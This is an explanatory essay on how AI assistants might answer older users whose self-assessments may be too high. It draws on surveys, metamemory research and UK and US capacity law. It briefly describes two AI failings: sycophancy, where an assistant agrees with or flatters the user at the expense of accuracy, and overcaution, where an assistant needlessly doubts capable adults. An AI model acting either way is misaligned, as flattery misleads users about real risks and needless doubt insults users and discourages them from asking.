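# How AI assistants should respond to older users who overestimate their own capacities

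## What is the difficulty, and who are the users?

AI assistants are software that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. They include chatbots that people type to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa. Some can also make bookings, pay for things or send messages for the user. Older users are people aged 65 or over, though many surveys start at 50. Their questions often contain a self-assessment, which is what a person says or believes about their own ability at a task. For example, a user might say that they drive well, keep up with their bills, will remember Thursday's appointment or can use a ladder safely. Some of these self-assessments are right and some are too high, but the assistant usually has only the user's word to judge them by.

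### Three drivers

Three 78-year-olds are planning separate trips, and each writes to an assistant, "I'm 78 and I'm fine to drive four hours at night."

The capable driver is right about her ability to make the drive. She sees well in the dark, has made the journey many times and stops when she is tired. The mistaken driver sees much less at night than he used to, but hasn't noticed because he rarely goes out after dusk. If someone showed him the risk, he would understand it and leave in the morning instead. The driver with dementia has not been diagnosed. She has started to get lost on roads she knows and forgets that it happened, and a list of risks may not change her mind.

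The assistant reads the same sentence each time, so it has no basis for answering the three differently unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them. Whoever decides how it should respond is therefore choosing one reply for a mixed group of people, and that reply can do harm in two ways.

An assistant can let a dangerous mistake pass when an older user plans a drive they can no longer make safely. It plans the route, suggests a petrol station and wishes the driver a good trip. A crash may hurt or kill the driver, a passenger, a cyclist or people in another car. Driving is a harder case than climbing a ladder because it can endanger people who took no part in the conversation and did not accept the risk, while a fall from a ladder usually hurts only the climber.

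The assistant can also err by doubting a capable adult. Nearly all of the harm then falls on the user. She is insulted, and she may cancel a visit she could have made safely or start to doubt other things she does well. She may also stop mentioning her age, or stop asking, so the assistant can't warn her when she does need it. This error leaves very little record, because nobody files a report when a 78-year-old stays home for no reason, as they would after a crash. A company that counts only the harms it can see will therefore tend to make its assistant doubt too many people.

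Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the share of people sending this sentence who should not make the drive, and *e* the share of those people whom a warning would stop. Let *H* be the average harm, to everyone on the road, when such a person drives anyway, and *D* the harm of doubting someone who was right. Warning everybody does more good than harm when

*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

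Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is twenty times *D*. If every warning worked, warning everybody would be worthwhile if more than one sender in 21 was wrong. If only a quarter of warnings worked, the threshold would rise to one in six. People like the driver with dementia lower *e*, so a group with many of them may be in more danger yet gain less from a warning.

The formula has two weaknesses. It adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable, and the capable driver could fairly object to being burdened because of other people's mistakes. It also includes only two options, giving a warning or staying silent. The assistant could instead ask when the user last drove at night. This would be only a minor inconvenience to the capable driver, and the three users may answer differently even though their opening sentences were the same.

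### What the assistant cannot see

A doctor who hears the same sentence can watch the patient walk, test his eyesight and memory, and read years of notes. A financial adviser whose client claims to be good with money can look at the accounts. A driver's daughter may have ridden with him last month and seen the new scrape on the car door. The doctor and the adviser also have legal and professional duties. The daughter doesn't, but she has known him all her life and can raise the matter again.

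An assistant typically has only text or a voice to go on, and no settled legal duty defines when it should speak up. Some products can now keep notes from earlier conversations or connect to a user's records, which could give the assistant more information, but few older people have let them. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 11% had shared a personal health document with an AI tool and 4% had connected their medical records or wellness apps. Of all respondents, including those who did not use AI, 69% were uncomfortable sharing health information with AI tools, most commonly because they would rather have a doctor explain their health. Even complete records would not show that the driver has dementia, because nobody has diagnosed her.

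### Calibration, impairment and sycophancy

The three drivers differ in calibration, which is how closely a person's self-assessment matches their measured performance. The capable driver is well calibrated, while the other two overestimate their ability. People can also underestimate themselves, and someone who does may give up driving when they could still drive safely. A group can look well calibrated on average even when many of its members are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The average is therefore weak evidence about any individual user.

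Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely able to live independently. Dementia is a decline severe enough to interfere with daily life. It affects memory, language and the processing of emotion, and over 50 million people worldwide live with it, according to *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing*, a study of a chatbot for older adults with cognitive impairment. A user with either condition may write a well-formed sentence that shows no sign of it.

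Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant tells all three drivers that they know their own limits best. This happens to be correct for the capable driver, which is part of why sycophancy is hard to spot.

### How many older people use assistants

The answer depends heavily on what a survey counts. In February 2025, the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging asked 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 about AI that they speak or type to. AARP surveyed 3,838 American adults online in September and October 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026. The best source on the oldest people is a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), published in July, which collected usable answers from 30,698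 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026.

| Survey | Age group | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging | 50–97 | Ever used AI they speak or type to | 55% |
| AARP | 50 and over | Use of AI | 30% |
| AARP | 50 and over | Use of platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 19% |
| Pew Research Center | 65 and over | Ever use chatbots | 23% |
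| DSIT | 75–84 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 18% |
| DSIT | 85 and over | Used generative AI in the past three months | 8% |

The Michigan figure is the highest largely because of voice assistants. *Older Americans are using AI* (Brewer, 2025), by a researcher who worked on the poll, reports that half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year and one in four a chatbot. Replies to the three drivers therefore have to work when read aloud as well as on a screen. DSIT's definition of generative AI covers systems that produce text, images, video or music, and workplace systems that act on their own. It leaves out people whose only AI is a voice assistant or a robot vacuum cleaner, so DSIT's figures for the over-75s probably understate how many of them talk to an assistant of some kind.

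Older adults' use of AI is rising quickly from a low base. AARP found that the share of over-50s using generative AI doubled from 9% in 2023 to 18% in 2024, and in its autumn 2025 survey 30% used AI. The 30% must include more than chatbots, because 19% in the same survey used ChatGPT and similar platforms. Pew found that chatbot use among over-65s rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, but it reworded the question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. Only 7% of over-65s use a chatbot daily, compared with about a third of adults under 50.

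AI use also falls with age among older people. In January 2025 AARP asked 1,148 people aged 50 and over about AI and chatbots. Of those in their fifties, 47% knew about them and used them, compared with 25% of those over 70. The British figures fall further, partly because fewer of the oldest people are online. DSIT found that 78% of people aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 and over had used the internet in the previous three months. Dividing the British usage figures by these percentages suggests a fairly small gap among internet users: about 23% of those aged 75 to 84 had used generative AI, and about 17% of those aged 85 and over.

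### What they use them for, and how far they trust them

Entertainment was the most common use in the Michigan poll, at 37% of all respondents, followed by information unrelated to health (30%), health information (14%) and social connection (12%). Pew found a similar pattern in how over-65s use chatbots, with 20% searching for information, 11% getting medical advice, and 2% or fewer looking for emotional support or companionship.

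Few people over 65 use chatbots, so the share who ask them for medical advice is the lowest of any age group. But those who do use chatbots are at least as likely as younger users to ask for medical advice (nearly half do, compared with roughly 40% of chatbot users under 65). AARP similarly found that 41% of over-50s who use AI had already asked it a health question. None of these surveys measured how often people tell an assistant what they can or cannot do, so nobody knows how common the three drivers' sentence is.

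In the Michigan poll, 54% of respondents had at least some trust in information from AI, and 46% had very little or none. The share with at least some trust was 70% among people who had used AI and 34% among those who had not. The poll cannot show whether using AI builds trust or whether trusting people are more likely to try it, but either way, the people an assistant talks to are more inclined to believe it than their age group as a whole. Users were also more likely than non-users to be confident that they could tell when AI information was wrong (57% against 41%), but this was a self-assessment that the poll did not test.

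Pew instead asked chatbot users how confident they were in using chatbots. About a quarter of those over 65 said they were extremely or very confident, compared with nearly half of those under 30. This result doesn't support the assumption that older users generally overestimate themselves.

What older people want from assistants is harder to count. AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026) draws on three-day diaries from 19 people aged 50 and over, 12 of whom also gave interviews. The sample is too small for percentages, but the diaries and interviews let people explain their views. They described independence as looking after themselves and making their own decisions. One man in the 65-to-79 group described it through driving: "I get in my car and I go." Another participant feared that AI would help him too much and leave him reliant on it. The participants over 80 were the most reluctant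 to hand over control.

Two of the participants' wishes apply directly to the drivers. Participants wanted an assistant to know basic facts about them from the start, including their age, health history and physical limitations, so that its first answer would suit them. They also wanted accurate, balanced information and disliked answers that simply agreed with them. Together, they seem to want an assistant that knows enough to disagree. This is in tension with the low share of people who have connected their records (4%) and with the participants' own worry that helpful monitoring can turn into surveillance. A person may also want frank advice in general but resent it on the evening of the trip.

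### Who is missing from the surveys

Hardly any of this evidence covers people like the driver with dementia. The American reports break down their results by factors such as age, health and education, but none gives separate figures for people with cognitive impairment. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi (2026) studied British older adults with and without mild cognitive impairment or early-stage dementia, because researchers knew little about how such people use web search and generative AI.

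The way survey firms find their respondents makes the gap worse. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out the Michigan poll and runs the panel behind AARP's survey of February 2026. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), AARP's respondents belong to a wider panel that represents people who live in households, a definition that normally excludes nursing homes. NORC does recruit people without home internet and offers telephone interviews, but 95% of active members prefer to answer online. Since 2025 it has also stopped routinely inviting members who leave a long run of surveys unanswered, and people whose memory is failing seem more likely than most to drop out this way.

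DSIT did better at reaching people offline, sending paper questionnaires to many addresses where it expected every resident to be 65 or over. But it left the detailed questions about AI use off the paper version, and it withheld some results on the AI skills of users aged 85 and over because the estimates were unreliable. The survey found that 8% of people aged 85 and over use generative AI, but it shows very little about what they ask it.

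Older users are also unusual for their generation. Brewer found that voice assistants and AI home security devices were more common among healthier, better educated and richer respondents. Of Americans over 65, 77% never use a chatbot, and Pew Research Center (2026) reports that most non-users of all ages are not interested and have no plans to start soon. Today's older users are therefore probably fitter, on average, than other people their age, and a larger share of them may be like the capable driver. That advantage will shrink as they age. Someone who started using a chatbot at 68 may still be using it at 80, and may by then have an impairment that neither the user nor the assistant has noticed.

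## How often do older people overestimate what they can do?

The share of older people who overestimate what they can do depends on the task, the measure and whether they have a brain disease. In *Age-related self-overestimation of step-over ability in healthy older adults*, Sakurai, Fujiwara and colleagues (2013) found that about a third of healthy people aged 75 and over overestimated the height of a bar they could step over.

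### Three different errors

A 78-year-old man who expects to recall 12 words from a list of 15 but recalls 9 has overestimated his memory. He may still be right that he remembers more than most men his age, and he may know that he remembers less than he did at 60.

Rating oneself too high against other people is a separate error, which psychologists call overplacement. Moore and Healy distinguished it from overestimation and from overprecision, which is being too sure that an answer is right. Failing to notice a change in one's own abilities is another error, because it involves a comparison with one's past. A driver can correctly believe that he is better than most 78-year-olds and still no longer be safe on a dark motorway. Surveys in which most people call themselves above average therefore don't show that those people overestimate what they can do.

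### How researchers measure them, and what goes wrong

The most direct method compares a self-rating with a test. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, describe a common formula for memory tests:

(estimated score − actual score) ÷ maximum score × 100

The man with the word list would score (12 − 9) ÷ 15 × 100, or 20. His estimate may be poor just because he has never taken such a test, and his result is only a rough guide to whether he will remember an appointment.

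To measure overplacement, researchers ask people to rate themselves against an average peer or to say what percentage of their peers they outperform. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants of all ages. People rated themselves well above the average peer, though less so for abilities than for personality traits. Some of them may have been right, since most drivers really are better than average if a few very bad drivers cause most of the crashes. Asking for a percentile avoids this problem because only half of any group can be above its midpoint.

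Where no test exists, researchers often ask the older person and a relative the same questions and subtract one set of answers from the other. Cacciamani and colleagues warn that anxiety, depression, personality and the strain of caring can distort relatives' reports, so an exhausted daughter may see more forgetting than there is. Relatives' reports are still useful. In *Spouse-Appraised Memory Functioning Predicts Memory Decline Better Than Subjective Memory Complaints*, a study of older adults at genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease (the most common cause of dementia), spouses' ratings predicted later memory loss better than the participants' own.

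Change over time is the hardest to measure, because the wording of the question can reverse the answer. In *Effects of age on a real-world What-Where-When memory task*, older people reported fewer everyday memory problems than young people did, but they also reported a greater decline since their school or college days. Memories are unreliable as well. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* compared how people remembered their health five years earlier with how people five years younger rated their health now. Every age group remembered its past health as better than the younger group rated its current health. People who idealise their past will report too much decline. Researchers can avoid relying on recall by asking the same person the same question in successive survey waves, but a person's idea of "good health" may change between 65 and 80.

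### How well healthy older adults judge their memory

In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023) used an online game to test metamemory, people's judgements of their own memory, in 304 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 83. Players saw a set of pictures for two seconds, then chose the one they recognised from a pair and moved a slider between "complete guess" and "absolutely certain". In a second task, they judged whether a display held more red or more blue shapes. The game became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone at about 71% correct. Before and after playing, players also estimated their rank among all players.

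Older players were as good as younger ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The memory score was 1.04 for players under 28 and 1.09 for those aged 68 and over, where 1 means that confidence matches accuracy as closely as the player's performance allows. But older players in this experiment were less confident on average and expected to rank lower, even though they performed just as well. The effect was small, with age accounting for about 6% of the variation in how people expected to rank on memory.

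The older volunteers also reached the same level of difficulty as the young, which suggests that they had unusually good memories for their age, but this probably doesn't explain their good judgement. In *Evidence for Age-Equivalent and Task-Dissociative Metacognition in the Memory Domain*, Zakrzewski, Sanders and Berry (2021) found that older adults whose memory was worse than young adults' still monitored it just as well.

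Other studies have found that older people judge their own memory less accurately than younger people do. *Exploring Age-Related Metamemory Differences using Modified Brier Scores and Hierarchical Clustering* reviews research showing that both young and old people tend to overestimate how many items they will recall, and that older people do so more. With practice, people lower their predictions, sometimes until they underestimate themselves. *False Recognition in Short-Term Memory* reports that older adults were more confident than young adults in memories of things they had not seen. *Computational assessment of memory function in kidney transplant recipients and donors* reports that self-ratings matched memory scores less closely in the older participants, though transplant recipients and donors may not resemble older people in general.

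These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different kinds of judgment. People rating an answer they have just given can go by how the memory felt, while people predicting how many items they will remember have to rely on a general belief about their memory, which may be years out of date. A user who says "I'll remember Thursday's appointment" is making the second, less reliable kind of judgment.

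### Overconfidence across adult life

Studies disagree on whether people become more overconfident about their knowledge as they age. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* cites some in which older adults knew the limits of their knowledge better than young adults did, some in which they were more overconfident, and some that found no difference. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. In *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?*, older adults were much too confident on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but only slightly overconfident, within the range that counts as good calibration, on a test that drew on knowledge built up over a lifetime.

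An age difference in overestimation can also be a statistical effect. People don't know their own ability exactly, so their guesses tend to lie closer to the middle of the scale than their true scores do. People who score near the bottom have more room to overestimate than to underestimate, and the reverse is true near the top. If ageing lowers scores on a hard test, older people will overestimate more even if they judge themselves as carefully as ever. McWilliams and colleagues adjusted the difficulty for each player for this reason.

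Physical tasks give the clearest evidence that overestimation increases with age. Sakurai and colleagues tested 71 young adults and 494 older adults who had no cognitive impairment and did not use a walking aid. An experimenter slowly raised or lowered a bar, and each person, watching from seven metres away, said "stop" at the greatest height they thought they could step over. They then tried to step over the bar at that height. All of the young adults succeeded, but 11.4% of people aged 60 to 74 failed, as did 32.5% of those aged 75 and over. People's estimates hardly changed with age, even though the height they could clear fell.

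The young adults passed because they had underestimated themselves, which left a safety margin. Many older adults still have a margin, but a smaller one. In *Crossing the Gap*, a study of how far people can step, older adults guessed 93 cm on average and managed 98 cm, while young adults guessed 111 cm and managed 128 cm. But the older participants in *In the Elderly, Failure to Update Internal Models Leads to Over-Optimistic Predictions* overestimated the height they could step over by an average of 10 cm. The typical older person may therefore guess too low in one study and too high in another, even when the movements are very similar.

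### Mild cognitive impairment and dementia

People's awareness of their own abilities doesn't decline steadily as Alzheimer's disease advances. Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (2026). At the earliest stage, when test scores are still normal, some people worry about small changes that nobody else can see, while others already notice less than their relatives do. Results for mild cognitive impairment are mixed. In Alzheimer's dementia, awareness is consistently much reduced across the studies. In one study, almost half of the patients with mild Alzheimer's overestimated their memory and did not revise their estimates after seeing how they had done. Feedback that helps healthy people correct their estimates may not help these patients.

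Cacciamani and colleagues pooled 18 studies to measure these differences in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people in a group vary. On average, people with mild cognitive impairment that affected their memory were 0.56 standard deviations less aware of their decline than healthy people, and people with mild Alzheimer's were 1.39 less aware. If awareness follows a bell curve in each group, about 29% of people with that form of mild cognitive impairment and about 8% of people with mild Alzheimer's are still more aware than the average healthy person.

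Unawareness of memory problems can also be an early warning of decline. In *Measurement of Dimensions of Self-awareness of Memory Function*, Mimmack, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023) followed 436 older adults whose cognition was normal at the start. Those who were less aware of their memory problems were more likely to decline later, while being unusually aware of them did not predict decline. In *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021) studied 44 people with mild cognitive impairment that affected memory. Over four years, 23 developed Alzheimer's dementia, and only people among those 23 had been unaware of their difficulties. Tsouvala and colleagues cite research linking memory complaints to a higher risk of dementia too, so complaints aren't a sign of good health.

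### Self-estimates and tested financial capacity

The same pattern appears with money. Giannouli and Tsolaki (2022), in *Self-Awareness of Cognitive Efficiency, Cognitive Status, Insight, and Financial Capacity*, tested 147 Greek adults aged 65 to 89. They recruited the patients from a memory clinic in Thessaloniki and the healthy controls from the community, and excluded people with depression or a history of stroke. Of the four groups, one had mild cognitive impairment that affected only memory, and another had problems with memory and at least one other ability. The groups were similar in age, education and sex.

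Each person took a financial test that covered handling cash, reading bank statements, paying bills, understanding financial concepts, making decisions and knowing what they owned. Right afterwards, they rated their performance on a line from −100 to +100, where 0 meant average for people of their age and education.

| Group | People | Average test score | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 30 | 211 | +4 |
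| Mild cognitive impairment, memory only | 41 | 186 | +18 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, memory and other abilities | 41 | 144 | +24 |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 35 | 118 | +37 |

Groups that performed worse rated their own performance higher. People with mild Alzheimer's scored 44% lower than the healthy controls but placed themselves furthest above average. The controls placed themselves close to average, so they did not show the tendency to rate oneself above average that Zell and colleagues found in the general population.

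Each group also gave itself about the same rating on every other test, whether of memory, attention or planning. The controls' averages were all between +3 and +5, and those of the people with mild Alzheimer's were between +31 and +42. They may have been reporting a general view of themselves instead of judging each performance.

The study is limited because it was small, three quarters of the participants were women, and comparing oneself with peers is not the same as estimating one's own score. Giannouli and Tsolaki also published an "awareness index", which should equal self-rated performance minus tested performance, both as percentiles. The index for mild Alzheimer's is 68.08, but their formula for converting self-ratings to percentiles gives 68.33 before any subtraction, so the published index seems to reflect little more than the self-ratings. The raw scores in the table are safer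 evidence. Self-ratings also varied widely among people with mild Alzheimer's (standard deviation 46 points), so some of them probably did not think they had done well.

### Anosognosia and denial

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own impairment, caused by the brain condition itself. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term in 1914 for people who did not know that a stroke had paralysed one side of their body. The diagnosis requires evidence of brain disease or injury, according to *Functional Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease*. Denial is a psychological defence against bad news that anyone may use, including people with healthy brains.

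When people notice a mistake, they normally compare it with what they believe about their abilities and change the belief. One explanation of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is that this change doesn't last. The disease damages recent memories more than old ones, so a person may notice a mistake but forget what it showed about their abilities. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the evidence for this idea, which is named for a self-image fixed in the past. The driver with dementia might get lost, be frightened and agree to stop driving, then sincerely say the next morning that she knows every road in the county.

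Denial and anosognosia can sound identical in a single conversation, and one person may have both. They may differ over time, since someone in denial may come to accept a diagnosis with support. Alexander, Martyr and Clare (2022), in *Changes in awareness of condition in people with mild-to-moderate dementia*, followed British people with dementia who were living at home. Of 917 participants, 83 acknowledged none of nine listed difficulties. A year later, 49 of that group were still in the study, and 28 of them acknowledged at least one difficulty. Some of the 34 who had left may have remained unaware, so the true rate of improvement could be lower. Still, a single denial of any problem doesn't show that a person is permanently unaware of their difficulties.

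The 83 people were 9% of the sample. *Pathological correlates of impaired self-awareness of memory function in Alzheimer's disease* cites estimates that 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia have some form of unawareness. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of unawareness. Alexander and colleagues counted anyone who admitted to a single difficulty as aware, but someone can admit to forgetting names and still badly overrate their driving.

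### Why people miss their own decline

Healthy people also fail to notice their decline because it is slow. A step that was easy last month is nearly as easy this month, so they have no reason on any given day to lower their estimate of what they can do. This fits the step-over test by Sakurai and colleagues, in which estimates hardly changed with age while ability fell.

Other people rarely correct the mistake. Zell and colleagues describe social norms against giving negative feedback, even to those close to us. A nervous passenger may say nothing and take the train next time. Habits also hide the loss. The mistaken driver rarely goes out after dusk, and someone who has paid the same bills for 20 years may not discover a problem until a new bill arrives.

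People also choose flattering comparisons. *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons* reviews research finding that, on health and ageing, older adults compare themselves with worse-off peers more often than with their own past. A woman can correctly think that she gets about better than her neighbours and never ask whether she gets about as well as she did five years ago. Some abilities are also part of a person's identity. If a man equates driving with independence, admitting that he drives worse would mean seeing himself as less independent.

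### Does optimism about ageing do any good?

Most older people feel younger than they are. In *Subjective age from childhood to advanced old age*, a meta-analysis of 294 studies, Pinquart and Wahl found that people over 60 felt 13% to 18% younger on average. At that rate, the three 78-year-old drivers would feel between 64 and 68. People who feel younger also tend to be in better health. But good health makes people feel young, so the link could exist even if feeling young had no effect on health.

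The link between feeling younger and having a better memory usually shrinks when studies follow the same people over time, which is a stronger test. *The Relationship between Subjective Aging and Cognition in Elderly People*, a systematic review, includes an American study of 3,427 adults in which people who felt younger had better memories at a single point in time, but changes in how old they felt were not significantly related to changes in their memory. In a large English study, feeling older predicted poorer word recall later, but this link was less than half as strong as the one at a single point in time. Even that small link could exist because an undiagnosed illness first makes people feel old and later harms their memory.

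The evidence on well-being is somewhat better. Hajek and König (2016), in *Negative Health Comparisons Decrease Affective and Cognitive Well-Being in Older Adults*, followed German adults aged 40 and over and compared each person with themselves over time, so fixed differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament, can't explain the results. People's well-being fell when they came to think their health was worse than other people's, but rose only slightly when they came to think it was better. Believing that one is doing badly may therefore affect well-being more than believing that one is doing well, although a real decline in health could produce the same result.

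Overconfidence can also lead to useful action. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* cites research in which people who overrated their knowledge of retirement planning did more planning. Overconfidence does harm when a task leaves little room for error, and Giannouli and Tsolaki suggest that people who overrate their financial skills may be easier to exploit. These findings don't show that an assistant would improve anyone's health by encouraging optimism, but they are a reason not to discourage people without cause. A 78-year-old who feels 65 can still judge correctly whether it is safe for them to climb a ladder.

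### Age and confidence as evidence

Age alone is weak evidence of overestimation. In the stepping test, people aged 75 and over were nearly three times as likely to overestimate themselves as people aged 60 to 74, but two in three people in the older group did not. In the memory game, older players were less confident than younger ones, so an assistant that expected them to be more overconfident would have been wrong.

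A person's confidence that they can do something is weak evidence of whether they can. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses that found a correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance, so self-ratings account for only about 8% of the variance in performance (0.29 squared). "I'm fine to drive" should therefore reassure an assistant only a little, but it isn't cause for alarm, because capable drivers say it too.

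Most users who rate themselves highly probably don't have Alzheimer's, even though people with mild Alzheimer's in the financial study gave themselves high ratings. If ratings in each group followed a bell curve, about 64% of those patients put themselves more than 20 points above average, compared with about 16% of the healthy controls. If, for illustration, five in every 100 users had mild Alzheimer's and the rest resembled the controls, about three of the five would rate themselves that highly, and so would about 15 of the other 95. About one in six of the users with such high ratings would therefore have the disease.

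Recent, specific facts about the task are better evidence of what a person can do than their age or confidence. If the mistaken driver says he last drove at night two winters ago, the assistant learns something he left out of his opening sentence. The driver with dementia may answer the same question from an outdated idea of her abilities and sound just as sure.

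## When may anyone overrule or steer an adult's own judgement?

Even if an assistant were certain that the mistaken driver sees badly at night, that would not give anyone the right to stop him for his own good. In England and Wales, as in many other places, adults may take risks with their own lives if they have decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Other people may take a decision away from an adult only if he lacks that capacity, with a few exceptions such as detention under mental health law. They can also influence his decision without taking it away, by warning him, asking questions or mentioning the safer option first. Whether they should is mostly an ethical question.

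### The test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone applying it to start by assuming that the person has capacity. Someone who thinks otherwise must show that incapacity is more likely than not, and must first have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide. An unwise decision does not prove incapacity, and neither does age or appearance alone, so "she is 78 and wants to drive at night" would not be enough.

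Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do one or more of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that assessors must decide whether the person can make the decision before they ask what causes any inability. Mrs Justice Lieven restated this sequence in *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)* (June 2026), a case in the Court of Protection, which rules on disputed capacity. The sequence protects people who already have a diagnosis such as dementia, because an assessor who starts from the diagnosis may treat every answer as a symptom.

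The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. For the night drive, these include the harm a crash could cause and what the driver would lose by staying at home. People can have capacity even if they need the facts in simple language or remember them only briefly, so the driver with dementia would not lose the right to decide just because she had forgotten the conversation by the next day.

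Capacity to decide on a task is different from skill at the task. The mistaken driver can understand and weigh the facts about his eyesight once he hears them, so he probably has capacity to decide whether to make the drive, even though he can't make it safely.

If a person lacks capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, that includes considering the person's wishes, feelings and values. The decision-maker must also consider whether a less restrictive option would serve the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an argument by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still have values of their own, even when they can no longer keep track of the facts. If the driver with dementia could not decide about driving, her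 wish to make the trip would still count, and a relative might take her.

### The American four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described a similar test for medical decisions in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The test covers a patient's ability to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. American legal standards vary by state but generally draw on these four abilities.

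| Act in England and Wales | American counterpart | What a driver would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Understand | Explain what could go wrong on a long night drive |
| Retain | None | Keep this in mind long enough to decide |
| Use or weigh | Appreciate and reason | Accept that the risk could apply to her, and compare going tonight with going tomorrow |
| Communicate | Communicate a choice | Make her decision known |

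The two lists match roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers treat them as equivalent in practice, but there is no consensus.

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) turns the four abilities into questions for doctors to ask. To test understanding, a doctor asks the patient to explain the problem and the treatment in their own words. To test reasoning, the doctor asks what makes one option better than another. The doctor judges how the patient reaches a decision, because patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable. Appelbaum argues that only people at the very bottom of the range of performance should count as incompetent.

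### One decision at one time

A person may be able to decide what to spend on groceries but not whether to sell the house, which involves more facts and consequences that are harder to foresee. Ability also varies from hour to hour. A drug may cause confusion that wears off before the next dose, and someone with moderate dementia may think less clearly in an unfamiliar place. Appelbaum therefore advises doctors to treat causes such as fever where they can and, if possible, to assess a person at two different times before concluding that they lack capacity.

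A diagnosis cannot replace judging a person's capacity one decision at a time. Appelbaum reports that more than half of people with mild-to-moderate dementia may have impaired capacity to decide about treatment or research, but many others may not. Courts also find these judgements hard. *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* (2025), a note from the legal commentary site Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a "near-continuous stream of cases" about applying time-specific capacity in real life.

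### Does a person have to know about their own impairment?

Lack of insight, meaning unawareness of one's own illness or limits, can prevent someone from using or weighing information, because people can't weigh a risk they don't believe they face. For *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020) searched 412 judgments published between 2007 and 2018 and found 53 that discussed a person's insight in this sense. In one case, a woman insisted that she never walked in the road and had excellent road sense. A doctor concluded that she could not understand or weigh the danger of going out alone, because she did not recognise how unsafe she was near traffic.

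However, none of the 53 judgments defined "lack of insight", which can mean that a person rejects a diagnosis, fails to see a risk or doesn't accept that they need care. In one of the cases, a woman with schizophrenia did not accept that she was ill, but the judge found that she could still decide whether to have her leg amputated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who, by contrast, was mistaken about the fact on which the decision depended. She was an elderly woman with dementia and gangrene who could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die without an amputation, but then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

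In the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis ruled that insight into one's own impairment is not part of the legal test for capacity. CT, a man in his fifties with an old head injury, had spent long periods homeless, and professionals disagreed about whether he could decide to leave hospital. The first judge found that he could not, partly because he was unable to weigh the effects of his impairments. Theis called this reasoning circular, since it would tend to make anyone with a mental impairment incapable. She also ruled that assessors must share the relevant information with the person and help them understand it, rather than expect them to identify it unaided. CT had told a social worker that his health would no longer let him fend for himself on the street.

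The Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that a patient who rejects a well-established medical fact may be unable to understand or weigh it, but that disbelief alone does not prove this. American practice seems stricter. Appelbaum writes that courts have recognised that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it. Under the English approach, the driver with dementia would not have to agree that she has dementia, but she would have to be able to take into account that she has been getting lost.

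### Should riskier choices face a stricter test?

Buchanan and Brock (1986) argued in *Deciding for Others* that the standard of competence should depend partly on how much harm or benefit a choice is likely to bring. They thought the purpose of assessing capacity was to balance a person's freedom against their welfare. If a mistake would do little harm, others should not interfere, even if the person's decision-making is weak, but they can require more understanding and better reasoning when a mistake could kill. Appelbaum also supports this "sliding scale", and Lord Donaldson, an English judge, said in 1992: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

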